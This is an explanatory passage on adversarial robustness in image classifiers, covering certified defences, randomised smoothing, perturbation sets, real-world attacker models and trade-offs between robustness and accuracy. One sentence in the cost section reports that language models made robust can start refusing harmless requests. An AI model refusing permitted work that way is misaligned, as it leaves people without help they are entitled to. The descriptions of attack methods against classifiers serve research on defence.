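In Melis and colleagues' comparison, a network called SortNet has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of 8/255, at 40.4%. This is higher than even AD-CERT's accuracy under attack. SortNet is designed so that changing every pixel by at most ε changes each class score by at most ε. If the right class leads by more than 2ε, no permitted change can alter the prediction, so it can be certified without a search. Training on extra, artificially generated images also improves such networks.

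The pairs in the table offer a fairer comparison than this 40.4% and the leaderboard's 75.28%. At 8/255, training for provability lowered accuracy by 5 points under attack and 20 points on clean pictures. The 35-point gap with the leaderboard is harder to interpret because the leaderboard network is far larger than the seven-layer networks in the table, and an attack result alone is consistent with any true robust accuracy from 0% to 75.28%.

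Proven robustness lags much further behind tested robustness on larger problems. For ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma certified 14.1% accuracy against changes of up to 1/255, and the same network scored 18.4% under AutoAttack. The best network on the ImageNet leaderboard keeps 62% accuracy under changes four times as large.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is another way to prove robustness, and it works on networks of any size because it doesn't depend on their internal details. It makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs them all through an ordinary classifier and takes a vote. The *smoothed classifier* is the classifier that returns the winner of an infinitely large vote. A small change to the picture barely changes the mix of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much.

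Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much. Let σ be the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, p<sub>A</sub> the probability that the ordinary classifier gives a noisy copy the winning class, and p<sub>B</sub> the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer can't change as long as the Euclidean length of the change is less than

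R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ⁻¹(p<sub>B</sub>)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29. In practice, people replace p<sub>B</sub> with its largest possible value, 1 − p<sub>A</sub>, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p<sub>A</sub>).

The proof is a worst-case argument over classifiers. Suppose we know only that the ordinary classifier assigns class A to a fraction p<sub>A</sub> of the noisy copies, and an adversary shifts the picture by δ. Of all the classifiers that fit this fraction, the one that does worst after the shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share of votes for A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p<sub>A</sub>) − |δ|/σ), which is above one half exactly when |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p<sub>A</sub>). Every other classifier that fits does at least as well, so A keeps its majority for any shift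 within this radius. No larger radius can be guaranteed from the same information, because a longer shift changes the flat-boundary classifier's majority vote.

For example, suppose σ = 0.25 and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the label "dog". The observed share is 0.99, but the true probability might be a little lower. A standard statistical calculation gives a lower limit of 0.989 with 99.9% confidence, so R = 0.25 × 2.29 = 0.57. If an adversary makes a change of length 0.5, "dog" still gets at least 61% of the vote.

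With pixels on a scale of 0 to 1, a change of length 0.57 could be large in one place or small everywhere. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, it changes each value by about 2.6 brightness levels out of 255. Changing every value by 8 levels has a length of 1.74, far outside the certificate. Smoothing results are therefore not comparable with the per-pixel results in the table above.

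The guarantee is probabilistic because nobody can calculate p<sub>A</sub> exactly for a neural network. At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong because of sampling error, or about ten in a test set of 10,000 pictures. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower limit on p<sub>A</sub> is only 0.9993, and R cannot exceed 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, R can reach 3.8σ, but certifying one ImageNet picture with that many took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds.

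The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier. The underlying network may be as fragile as ever on a picture without the noise, so anyone who wants the protection has to run the vote every time. A vote with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the result was too close to give an answer on 12% of pictures. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1%. An attacker can exploit this by looking for a change within the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie. The system then gives no answer instead of a wrong one, which may not be acceptable in a moving car.

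More noise allows larger radii but makes pictures harder to recognise. In 2019, a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, it had 44% clean accuracy and 12% certified accuracy at radius 3. The method has changed little since. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses the same formula with σ = 0.25, 10,000 copies and the same confidence level, and measures certified accuracy at radius 0.25.

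### Beyond the certificate

Certified accuracy is measured on labelled test pictures. A picture that arrives after deployment has no label, so its certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. Errors in the test labels cause a similar problem, because certified accuracy can then count a stable wrong answer as correct.

A certificate for changes of 8/255 also usually doesn't cover the same photograph shifted one pixel to the left, because the shift changes some pixels at sharp edges by much more than that. Croce and colleagues therefore describe robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient.

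The certificate also doesn't cover the rest of the system. In a car, other software finds the sign in the camera image, crops and resizes it, and later decides whether to brake. The certificate covers only the classifier's step from pixels to label, so an attacker who can make the car crop the wrong part of the scene doesn't need to fool the classifier. Verifying the whole system would require a mathematical statement of what it should do, and Kohli and colleagues point out that correct behaviour is often difficult to state precisely. "Brake when a careful driver would" is much harder to write as an inequality than "the label stays the same".

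## Whether the chosen set covers real-world variation

A limit on wind speed suits an autopilot because it captures most of what is dangerous about turbulence, so a plane that survives every gust up to the limit also survives ordinary weather. Photographs have no obvious equivalent. Researchers usually limit the change to each pixel, because the resulting set of images is easy to define and search, and hope that robustness within that set carries over to snow, blur, odd camera angles and real attackers. Some of it carries over, mainly to random noise and blur, but much of it doesn't, and adversarial training makes a classifier worse on a few kinds of variation.

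### Common perturbation sets

The table lists the usual sets for images. The limits are typical of CIFAR-10 experiments in which pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Set | What the adversary may do | Typical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Per pixel (ℓ∞) | Change every value a little | 8/255 for each value |
| Euclidean (ℓ2) | Make any change of limited length | Length 0.5 |
| Total change (ℓ1) | Make any change whose absolute values have a limited sum | Sum of 2000/255, or 7.8 |
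| Rotation and shift | Turn and move the picture | 30 degrees and 3 pixels |
| Patch | Replace everything in one region | Size of the region |

These sets overlap only partly. With a total budget of 7.8, an adversary can turn seven of the picture's 3,072 values from black to white, which the per-pixel limit forbids. The same budget spread evenly over the picture changes each value by less than one brightness level out of 255. Croce and colleagues list other sets proposed to match human vision more closely, including changes of colour and changes to a neural network's internal description of the picture.

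The pixel-based sets can exclude a shift of a single pixel. If a picture of 32 by 32 pixels is black on the left half and white on the right, moving it one pixel to the left turns 32 pixels from black to white. A person would hardly notice, but each of those pixels has three colour values, so 96 values go from 0 to 1. The largest change to any value is about 32 times the per-pixel limit. The Euclidean length of the change is √96, or about 9.8, which is about 20 times its limit, and the total change of 96 is 12 times its limit. Raising the limits does not help, because a per-pixel limit large enough to include this shift would let the adversary replace the picture with any other.

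A pixel-based set can also include too much. Salman and colleagues describe a toy task in which a single pixel determines the label. That pixel has a brightness of, say, 4 levels in one class and 0 in the other, and every other pixel is always 0. An ordinary classifier can solve this task perfectly. But if the adversary may change each pixel by 8 levels, it can make any picture identical to one from the other class. No classifier can then label both correctly, and adversarial training teaches the model to ignore the only pixel that distinguishes the classes. A classifier that looks for hairline cracks in photographs of welds could have the same problem.

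### What real attackers do

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, make a more basic complaint. Most defence papers of the time justified small pixel limits as protection against attackers, but hardly any identified an attacker who would respect them. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit:

- **An indistinguishable change.** The attacker receives a picture and must alter it so that nobody could tell.
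- **A change that preserves the content.** Someone illegally streaming a boxing match must get past a copyright filter, but the viewers will put up with obvious cropping.
- **An input that does not look suspicious.** A banned visitor can wear any disguise that a guard would take for a real face.
- **An input with a required payload.** Spam must carry its advertisement, and malware must still run.
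- **Any input at all.** A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no convincing real example of an attack that requires the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, which is the case a small pixel limit matches most closely. The standard road sign example fits poorly. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car needs a way to cope with a missing sign even without an attacker.

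In the simplest attack in their paper, the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training can make this easier, because it often raises the error rate on such pictures. Based on the accuracy of Madry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 networks on unaltered pictures, an attacker would need to try about 8 random pictures on average to find one that the adversarially trained network gets wrong, and about 21 for the ordinary network.

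Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the adversarially trained MNIST network, which had withstood many attacks that stayed within the limit on pixel changes used in its training. They left each digit and its immediate surroundings alone and changed the background without limit. The digits remained easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also fooled the network, typically within six tries, and required no access to its parameters or training data.

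One of the two main replies is that small changes set a minimum standard. If an invisible change can fool a classifier, an attacker with more freedom can fool it too. That seems right as a test, but training a network to pass it doesn't necessarily improve anything else. The network could even become less robust to changes outside the set as it becomes more robust to those inside it.

The other reply is that small pixel changes were always a controlled test problem. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy chose them in 2014 because they are easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would also work on harder problems. A picture very close to a labelled one should have the same label, so nobody has to label it again. According to Gilmer and colleagues, by 2018 the best solutions came from training directly on the test measure, and they did not seem to generalise to other kinds of attack.

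Ian Goodfellow was himself one of the paper's five authors, and he dissented from part of it. His co-authors treated a higher error rate on ordinary test pictures as a loss of security. He answered that attackers care about whether errors are easy to find and repeat, not how many there are. The fast gradient sign method tries only one point near each picture, yet it reliably finds an error in most undefended networks. He proposed choosing a model by estimating how often attackers will appear. For the two CIFAR-10 networks above, adversarial training added 42.3 points of accuracy under a strong attack and cost 7.9 points on unaltered pictures. If a share *p* of inputs come from such an attacker, the robust network is better overall when

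42.3*p* > 7.9(1 − *p*),

that is, when *p* is above about 16%. This is a sensible way to make the decision, but it requires a forecast of how often attacks occur, which worst-case design was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Training against several kinds of change

Adding more kinds of change to the set may be harder than it sounds. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) show why in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They analyse an artificial task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. One strong feature usually equals the label. Each of *d* weak features equals the label times a tiny number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

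Suppose *d* is 10,000 and η is 0.03. Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but their sum averages +300 or −300 with a standard deviation of only 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An adversary who can change every feature by 0.06 can reverse the sum but barely affects the strong feature, so a classifier can resist this adversary by relying on the strong feature. If the adversary can instead change the features by a total of 2, it can reverse the strong feature but barely affects the sum, so the classifier can rely on the sum.

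No classifier can resist both adversaries. If the per-feature adversary reverses the weak features of an example from class +1, and the total-budget adversary reverses the strong feature of an example from class −1, both examples end up with a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1, with exactly the same probabilities. Any answer the classifier gives is therefore wrong for one of the two. Averaged over the two attacks, its error rate is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

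Tramèr and Boneh do not claim that the conflict is unavoidable for real pictures, which are much less tidy. They measured the conflict by training networks on whichever of two attacks did more damage to each picture. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. The per-pixel limit was 4/255, half the usual one.

| Attacks in training | Unaltered | Per pixel | Total change | Rotation and shift |
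|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| Per pixel | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.9% |
| Total change | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | not tested |
| Rotation and shift | 94.9% | 0.0% | not tested | 82.5% |
| Per pixel and total change | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | not tested |
| Per pixel and rotation | 93.1% | 69.6% | not tested | 75.2% |

Training on per-pixel changes raised accuracy under rotation by only three points, and training on rotations did not improve accuracy under per-pixel changes. Training on both worked fairly well. The model trained on both was 65.7% accurate when the adversary could choose the worse of a per-pixel change and a rotation for each picture. If the two had not conflicted, one could expect at most 71.0%, the lower of the scores from the two models trained and tested on a single kind of change. The loss of about five points is modest, given that the model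 covers a second kind of change.

An adversary can also combine the changes. Tramèr and Boneh let an adversary use part of the rotation limit and the remaining share of the pixel limit on the same picture, and accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, the same method reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. A list of separate sets therefore doesn't cover their combinations, and real photographs are often dark, blurred and tilted at once. The computation also grows in proportion to the number of attacks on the list.

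Results were worst on MNIST when all three attacks were pixel-based. Networks trained on a single attack scored between 72% and 91% against that attack, but a network trained on all three scored 52.4% against the worst of them. Gradient masking explains part of this gap. Like Madry and colleagues' MNIST network, the network trained on all three learned to cut off pixel values below a threshold. The gradient is zero below that threshold, so gradient-based versions of two of the three attacks failed during training, and the network never learned to resist them. Attacks that use no gradients broke it easily.

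### Noise, blur and fog

The best evidence that robustness carries over comes from random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a linear classifier. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each value in a picture, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. The distance from the original picture to the nearest error is then exactly

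*d* = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

which matches the certified radius in randomised smoothing. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is much further off, at 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. So if one random change in a hundred causes an error, a deliberate change 24 times smaller can cause one too.

Ford and colleagues found that neural networks roughly follow this formula, even though they are not linear. For several networks, they measured how much noise produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most results were near the line for a linear classifier. Adversarial examples are therefore about as close as one would expect from a network's errors in noise.

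A theorem about Gaussian noise also applies to every classifier. Suppose a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture, where μ is below one half and the noise has standard deviation σ. Then at least half of all the noisy copies are within a distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Moving errors farther from the noisy copies than this requires reducing the error rate in noise. The theorem depends on the geometry of Gaussian noise, so it doesn't cover variation such as snow.

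Ford and colleagues tested other kinds of damage with a benchmark of 15 corruptions, such as blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Adversarial training improved scores on CIFAR-10 overall, especially for blur. But adding random noise to the training pictures, an average-case method with a very crude model of variation, gave a slightly better overall score.

Both methods made the network much worse on fog and low contrast. At the most severe level of contrast loss, the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one. A likely explanation is that low contrast shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the adversarially trained network has learned to ignore small differences. If so, this is a realistic version of Salman and colleagues' one-pixel task.

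This kind of robustness can be narrow. An ImageNet classifier trained with noise was 57% accurate on the most severe noise when researchers added it to the images in memory. It was 10% accurate on the published benchmark files, which store the noisy images as JPEGs, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

Croce and colleagues compared many robust CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted pictures, a newly collected test set and pictures from a different source. Networks with higher robust accuracy also tended to be more accurate on all three. Many were significantly more accurate than an ordinary network on corrupted pictures, particularly those trained with a Euclidean limit. Robustness may not explain the correlation, because the more robust networks were often more accurate on the original test set too, and a generally better network would be expected to do better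 everywhere. The robust networks with a per-pixel limit were also worse than an ordinary network at detecting pictures from an unfamiliar dataset, which matters if a system should alert a person when conditions change.

### Natural shifts

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate robustness to a change in the data from higher accuracy overall. Suppose one model falls from 80% on the usual test set to 75% on a new one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the new pictures but loses 14 points rather than 5. The researchers plotted the accuracy of 78 ordinary ImageNet models on both the usual and new test sets and fitted a curve. A useful method should improve two measures. A model's *effective robustness* is its accuracy on the new pictures minus what the curve predicts from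 its accuracy on the old ones. Its *relative robustness* is its accuracy on the new pictures minus that of the same model without the robust training.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" reports tests of 204 models in 213 conditions. The natural shifts used only unmodified photographs, such as a new ImageNet test set collected in the same way as the original, and pictures of household objects in unusual settings. On the new test set, effective robustness correlated at 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions. Its correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks was −0.05, so a model's resistance to attacks was practically no help in predicting how well it would cope with new photographs.

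Results on video were mixed. Taori and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on one frame from each video with its accuracy on the nearby frame it handled worst. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so the change between them is a natural version of a small perturbation. Adversarially trained models lost less accuracy than the curve predicted, by 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on the other. But they were less accurate to begin with, and among models with the same design, adversarial training reduced accuracy on the worst frames by 8.5 points on one set and 0.7 on the other. An ordinary model would therefore usually still have been the better choice for video.

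Adversarial training had a clearer success on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One model trained with PGD had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. This may be because adversarial training discourages reliance on fine detail, and fine texture is a poor guide to what a sculpture represents. However, this result is for one model, and the pattern did not hold for the other shifts.

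Training on much more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it helped only a little. In the best case, it reduced the loss of accuracy on the fresh ImageNet test set from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another model trained on 300 million pictures gained nothing. For these models, all from 2020 or earlier, resistance to small attacks was a poor substitute for measuring performance on real photographs. The figures do not show how today's much larger models cope with such shifts.

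Collecting photographs that a model gets wrong does not solve the problem either. The ImageNet-A test set contains only natural photographs that one network, a ResNet-50, misclassified. Less accurate networks scored close to chance on it, but among more accurate ones, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The photographs were hard for that ResNet-50 and similar networks but less hard for later ones.

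### Reusing robust networks for new tasks

Robust networks also have an advantage when adapted to new tasks, which is easy to confuse with coping with new conditions. Developers often train a network on ImageNet and then adapt it to a task with less data, such as telling aircraft models apart. Salman and colleagues compared robust and ordinary ImageNet networks on 12 such tasks. In one experiment they trained only a simple classifier on the fixed network's outputs, and in another they retrained the whole network. The table shows accuracy for some of the tasks.

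| Task | Fixed, robust | Fixed, ordinary | Retrained, robust | Retrained, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 81.3% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2% | 60.1% | 89.2% | 86.2% |
| Aircraft | 44.2% | 38.5% | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Food | 69.3% | 65.7% | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| Flowers | 92.1% | 91.8% | 96.9% | 97.1% |

With the network fixed, the robust version had a higher average score on all 12 tasks. The average gain was about five points, but the two CIFAR tasks accounted for more than half of the total gain. With full retraining, the average gain was less than one point. The robust networks made these gains despite being less accurate on ImageNet, so adversarial training had apparently taught them more reusable features.

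The best perturbation limit varied widely between tasks. It was a Euclidean length of 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, while limits about ten times smaller tended to work better for the other tasks. Salman and colleagues suspected that tasks with fine visual detail need smaller limits. When they shrank all the pictures to CIFAR's resolution and enlarged them again, which removes the fine detail, the differences between tasks largely disappeared. A developer who wants these gains therefore has to tune the limit on data from the new task. The developer also trains the network on labelled examples from that task, so the results do not show that a robust network can handle an unfamiliar condition without such training.

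### Learning what variation looks like

One way to repair the set is to build it from real variation. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, replace the small pixel change with a function G, which takes a picture and a setting z and returns the same scene under different conditions. The objective becomes

min over θ of E[ max over z in Z of L(θ, G(x, z), y) ],

where Z is the range of permitted settings. The structure is the same as in ordinary adversarial training, but the adversary now adjusts the weather instead of the pixels.

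In a crude model of fog, G mixes the picture with a uniform grey of brightness 200, in the proportion z. At z = 0.5, a black pixel goes from 0 to 100 and a white one from 255 to 227.5. The black pixel changes by more than 12 times the usual limit of 8, but the adversary controls only z and cannot add the fine static that a per-pixel attack produces. The search is also far simpler because it covers one dimension instead of 3,072.

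Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and nobody has an exact formula for snow on a camera lens, so the function G can also be a neural network that learns from pictures taken in different conditions. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, returns to the method and tests it on several datasets, including one of traffic signs. He also reuses models of variation learned on one dataset with another. Where that works, an engineer who has a model of how snow changes images of one set of signs doesn't have to train a new one for the next set.

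This approach brings back some of the modelling that worst-case design was supposed to avoid. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* says the approach can extend to other applications as long as one can obtain accurate models of how the data vary. If the learned model G covers only light snow, the guarantee excludes blizzards, and if G draws snow badly, the classifier may learn to withstand changes that real snow never causes. The engineer still doesn't need to know how often it snows, but does need data to learn how weather changes a picture, which has the same role here as the wing in Recht's autopilot example.

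### Preparing for unforeseen attacks

The other repair tries to make robustness spread beyond the set used in training. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, consider a designer who trains against a known set S and then meets a larger, unknown set T. They divide the classifier into a feature extractor h, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a final step that turns those numbers into an answer. The *variation* of h over a set N is

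V(h, N) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ],

where N(x) contains the permitted versions of picture x. It measures how far apart an adversary can push the features of two versions of the same picture. If the final step and the loss change only gradually with the features, then the extra loss under the unknown set is at most a constant times V(h, T).

The designer cannot calculate V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that some increasing function s satisfies V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor the designer might use, and that s shrinks to zero as its input does. Reducing the variation over the known set then also lowers the bound for the unknown one. In training, they penalize the largest distance an attack can create between the outputs for two versions of a picture.

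The table shows the effect on a CIFAR-10 network. "Warping" bends the picture slightly. In the last column, the adversary chooses the worst of the training attack, larger pixel changes, warping and recolouring.

| Attack in training | Penalty | Unaltered | Same attack | Same attack or warping | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per pixel, 8/255 | No | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Per pixel, 8/255 | Yes | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
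| Euclidean, 0.5 | No | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Euclidean, 0.5 | Yes | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

The rows without the penalty show how little ordinary adversarial training transfers to other attacks. A network that resists 66.7% of Euclidean attacks almost always fails once the adversary can also warp the picture. The penalty helps a good deal, particularly against warping, but accuracy against all the attacks is still below 13%, and one of the two networks lost ten points of accuracy on unaltered pictures.

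The theory also depends on the function s, whose existence has to be justified. Dai and colleagues prove that one exists for certain linear feature extractors and pixel-based sets. For neural networks, they measured variation on hundreds of trained models and found that a straight line could bound the results, but its slope depended heavily on the sets. When they doubled a per-pixel limit, variation over the larger set was at most 1.72 times the original. When they added per-pixel changes to a Euclidean set, it was up to 16 times as large. If the known set contains only the unaltered picture, its variation is always zero and gives no information about variation over any other set. Assuming that s exists therefore means assuming that unknown variation is related to known variation in a particular way, and nobody can check this for an attack they have not thought of.

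Starting from a different set of changes helps. Dai and colleagues also trained networks against changes that are small according to LPIPS, which measures visual similarity using a neural network's features. With a limit of 1 on this measure, a larger network scored 27.8% without the penalty and 28.8% with it against a similar mixture of attacks, so nearly all of that result came from choosing a more realistic set. However, LPIPS is itself a model of human vision, and Gilmer and colleagues had pointed out that it is awkward to use neural networks to define tests for other neural networks. As a more practical alternative, they suggested holding back whole families of harmless changes during training and using them only for testing.

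### Robots trained in simulation

Robotics engineers face the same choice between sampling variations and searching for the worst one. They often train a robot's controller in a simulator, because training on real robots is slow and breaking them is expensive. *Robot Learning From Randomized Simulations*, a review of this work, notes that every simulator is built on models and therefore imperfect. The real robot may be heavier than its simulated version, or the floor more slippery.

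The usual remedy is domain randomisation. Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on robot learning, writes the simulator as

x<sub>t+1</sub> = f(x<sub>t</sub>, u<sub>t</sub>, e),

where x is the robot's state, u is the control signal and e stands for uncertain quantities such as mass and friction. Engineers vary e at random and train one controller that works for many values of it. The slides describe this as "Essentially, robust control!", but the description is loose. Sampling e at random and minimising the average cost is an average-case method. In *Reticulating Splines* (2026), another post from his control course, Recht compares it instead to dual control, a field from the 1960s that minimised expected cost over a distribution of possible systems.

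The distribution is again hard to specify. An engineer may know roughly how slippery floors can get, but Recht asks what the right distribution of friction coefficients would be. One answer is to make the simulator adversarial, so that it searches for the settings that make the robot fail and trains the robot more on those. The engineer then needs to know only the range of friction coefficients. Recht adds that people dislike this approach because it makes robots overcautious, which is also engineers' complaint about H-infinity control.

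Finding the range can be difficult too, because engineers usually have to measure a robot while its safety controller is running. Suppose a single number x describes the robot and changes according to

x<sub>t+1</sub> = ax<sub>t</sub> + bu<sub>t</sub>,

while the safety controller sets u = −0.5x. If a = 1 and b = 1, each step halves x. If a = 1.5 and b = 2, each step also halves x, so no amount of data from this controller can tell the two robots apart. Now replace it with u = −1.3x. The first robot multiplies x by −0.3 at each step and settles down quickly. The second multiplies it by −1.1, so it swings back and forth ever more widely until something breaks. An adversarial simulator that includes only the first pair of values will approve the new controller.

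The Stanford course distinguishes wrong parameters, such as mass, from effects that the simulator's equations leave out, such as complicated airflow around a drone. Neither random nor adversarial choices of e can produce an effect that is missing from f. Adding detail to the model doesn't always help, though. Recht describes a paper on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car worked as well as a more accurate one. In his view, a model has to be right in exactly the places that matter for control, and engineers usually can't tell in advance which those are.

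In practice, engineers test whether the chosen set covers real-world variation by deploying the robot, seeing what goes wrong, adding the missing effect to the simulator and training again. This suits a warehouse robot that can fall over a few times without hurting anyone, but not an aircraft, which may be destroyed by the first failure the simulator didn't model.

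## The cost in average accuracy, data and computation

Protecting a linear programme against small errors often worsens its objective value by less than 1%, but making an image classifier robust requires much larger sacrifices. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Madry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network by about eight percentage points and multiplied the computation by about eight. Language models made robust can similarly start refusing harmless requests. Researchers disagree about whether better methods could remove the loss of accuracy, partly because their theorems assume different kinds of data.

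### A task that forces a choice

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, even against a single adversary. The task has the same kinds of features as Tramèr and Boneh's task with two incompatible adversaries: one strong feature that equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability *p*, and *d* weak features that each equal the label times η, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

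With *p* = 0.9, *d* = 900 and η = 0.1, a single weak feature has the right sign only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 has the right sign 99.9% of the time, because its mean is 0.1 in the direction of the label and its standard deviation is only 1/√900, or 0.033. But an adversary who can change every feature by 0.2 moves that mean from 0.1 to −0.1, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The same adversary can't flip the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 90% accurate with or without the attack.

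No cleverer classifier gets the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's clean accuracy is 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most δ*p*/(1 − *p*), which is 9δ in this example:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 95% | 45% |
| 90% | 90% |

After the attack, an example from class +1 has weak features that look exactly like those of class −1, while its strong feature usually still points to +1. The same combination occurs without any attack in class −1 whenever the strong feature is wrong, so the classifier has to give the same answer in both cases. Trusting the strong feature is right in the attacked case, which covers 90% of examples, and wrong in the natural case, which covers 10%. Each point of clean accuracy given up therefore gains at most nine points of robust accuracy. More data would not help, because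 the bound applies even to a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this adversary does not produce proper adversarial examples. With the numbers above, suppose the strong feature is +1 and the attack has made the weak features average −0.1. Someone who knew how the data are generated, but not that there had been an attack, would put the odds at about seven million to one in favor of the label −1. By that standard the attack has changed the right answer, which a perturbation set isn't supposed to allow. The paper accepts that other definitions may lead to other conclusions, and Tsipras and colleagues keep the original label. Keeping it seems the better choice for photographs, provided that people can still see what the picture shows. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after someone adds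 a faint texture that is more common in pictures of cats.

Some evidence suggests that real data resemble the artificial task. When Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST digits, the ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one did not. Ordinary training also produced a fairly robust classifier when they left those pixels out. Putting them back raised accuracy and reduced robustness.

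The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. With few training examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, presumably because the altered pictures served as extra examples. With the full training set, clean accuracy was lower than after ordinary training.

### Separated classes and richer classifiers

The two classes in that task overlap because noise can give an example from one class the features of the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether classes also overlap in standard image datasets. For each image, they found the closest image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value. The table gives the smallest distances they found, in brightness levels out of 255.

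| Dataset | Usual attack limit | Between training pictures | Between test and training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

The figures for the last two datasets leave out a few very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels. In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures from different classes differ by at least 54 brightness levels in at least one pixel. An adversary who can change each pixel in both pictures by up to 8 levels can reduce that difference by only 16 levels.

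Yang and colleagues prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the closest members of any two classes are at least 2*r* apart. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. If an adversary moves an input by less than *r*, it is still within *r* of its own class and more than *r* from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

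Building the theorem's classifier requires a list of every picture that could occur, which nobody has. The theorem gives no method for learning the classifier from a sample, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that gaps between classes in finite datasets don't prove that the underlying classes are separated. They attribute the loss of accuracy to training methods. The most robust networks in their experiments did much better on training pictures than on test pictures. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this difference for two robust training methods and raised test accuracy on both unaltered and adversarially altered pictures.

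Whether robustness reduces accuracy also depends on the kind of classifier. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, describes a task in which the label is −1 or 1, and every feature equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. With 40,000 features, their sum averages +800 or −800, depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 200, so its sign almost always matches the label. An adversary who can change every feature by 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000 and reverse its sign. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier for this task is vulnerable. Linear classifiers face a trade-off because those that use more features are more accurate but easier to attack. Rounding each feature to the nearer of −1 and 1 before adding them removes this trade-off, because it undoes the attack completely without reducing accuracy.

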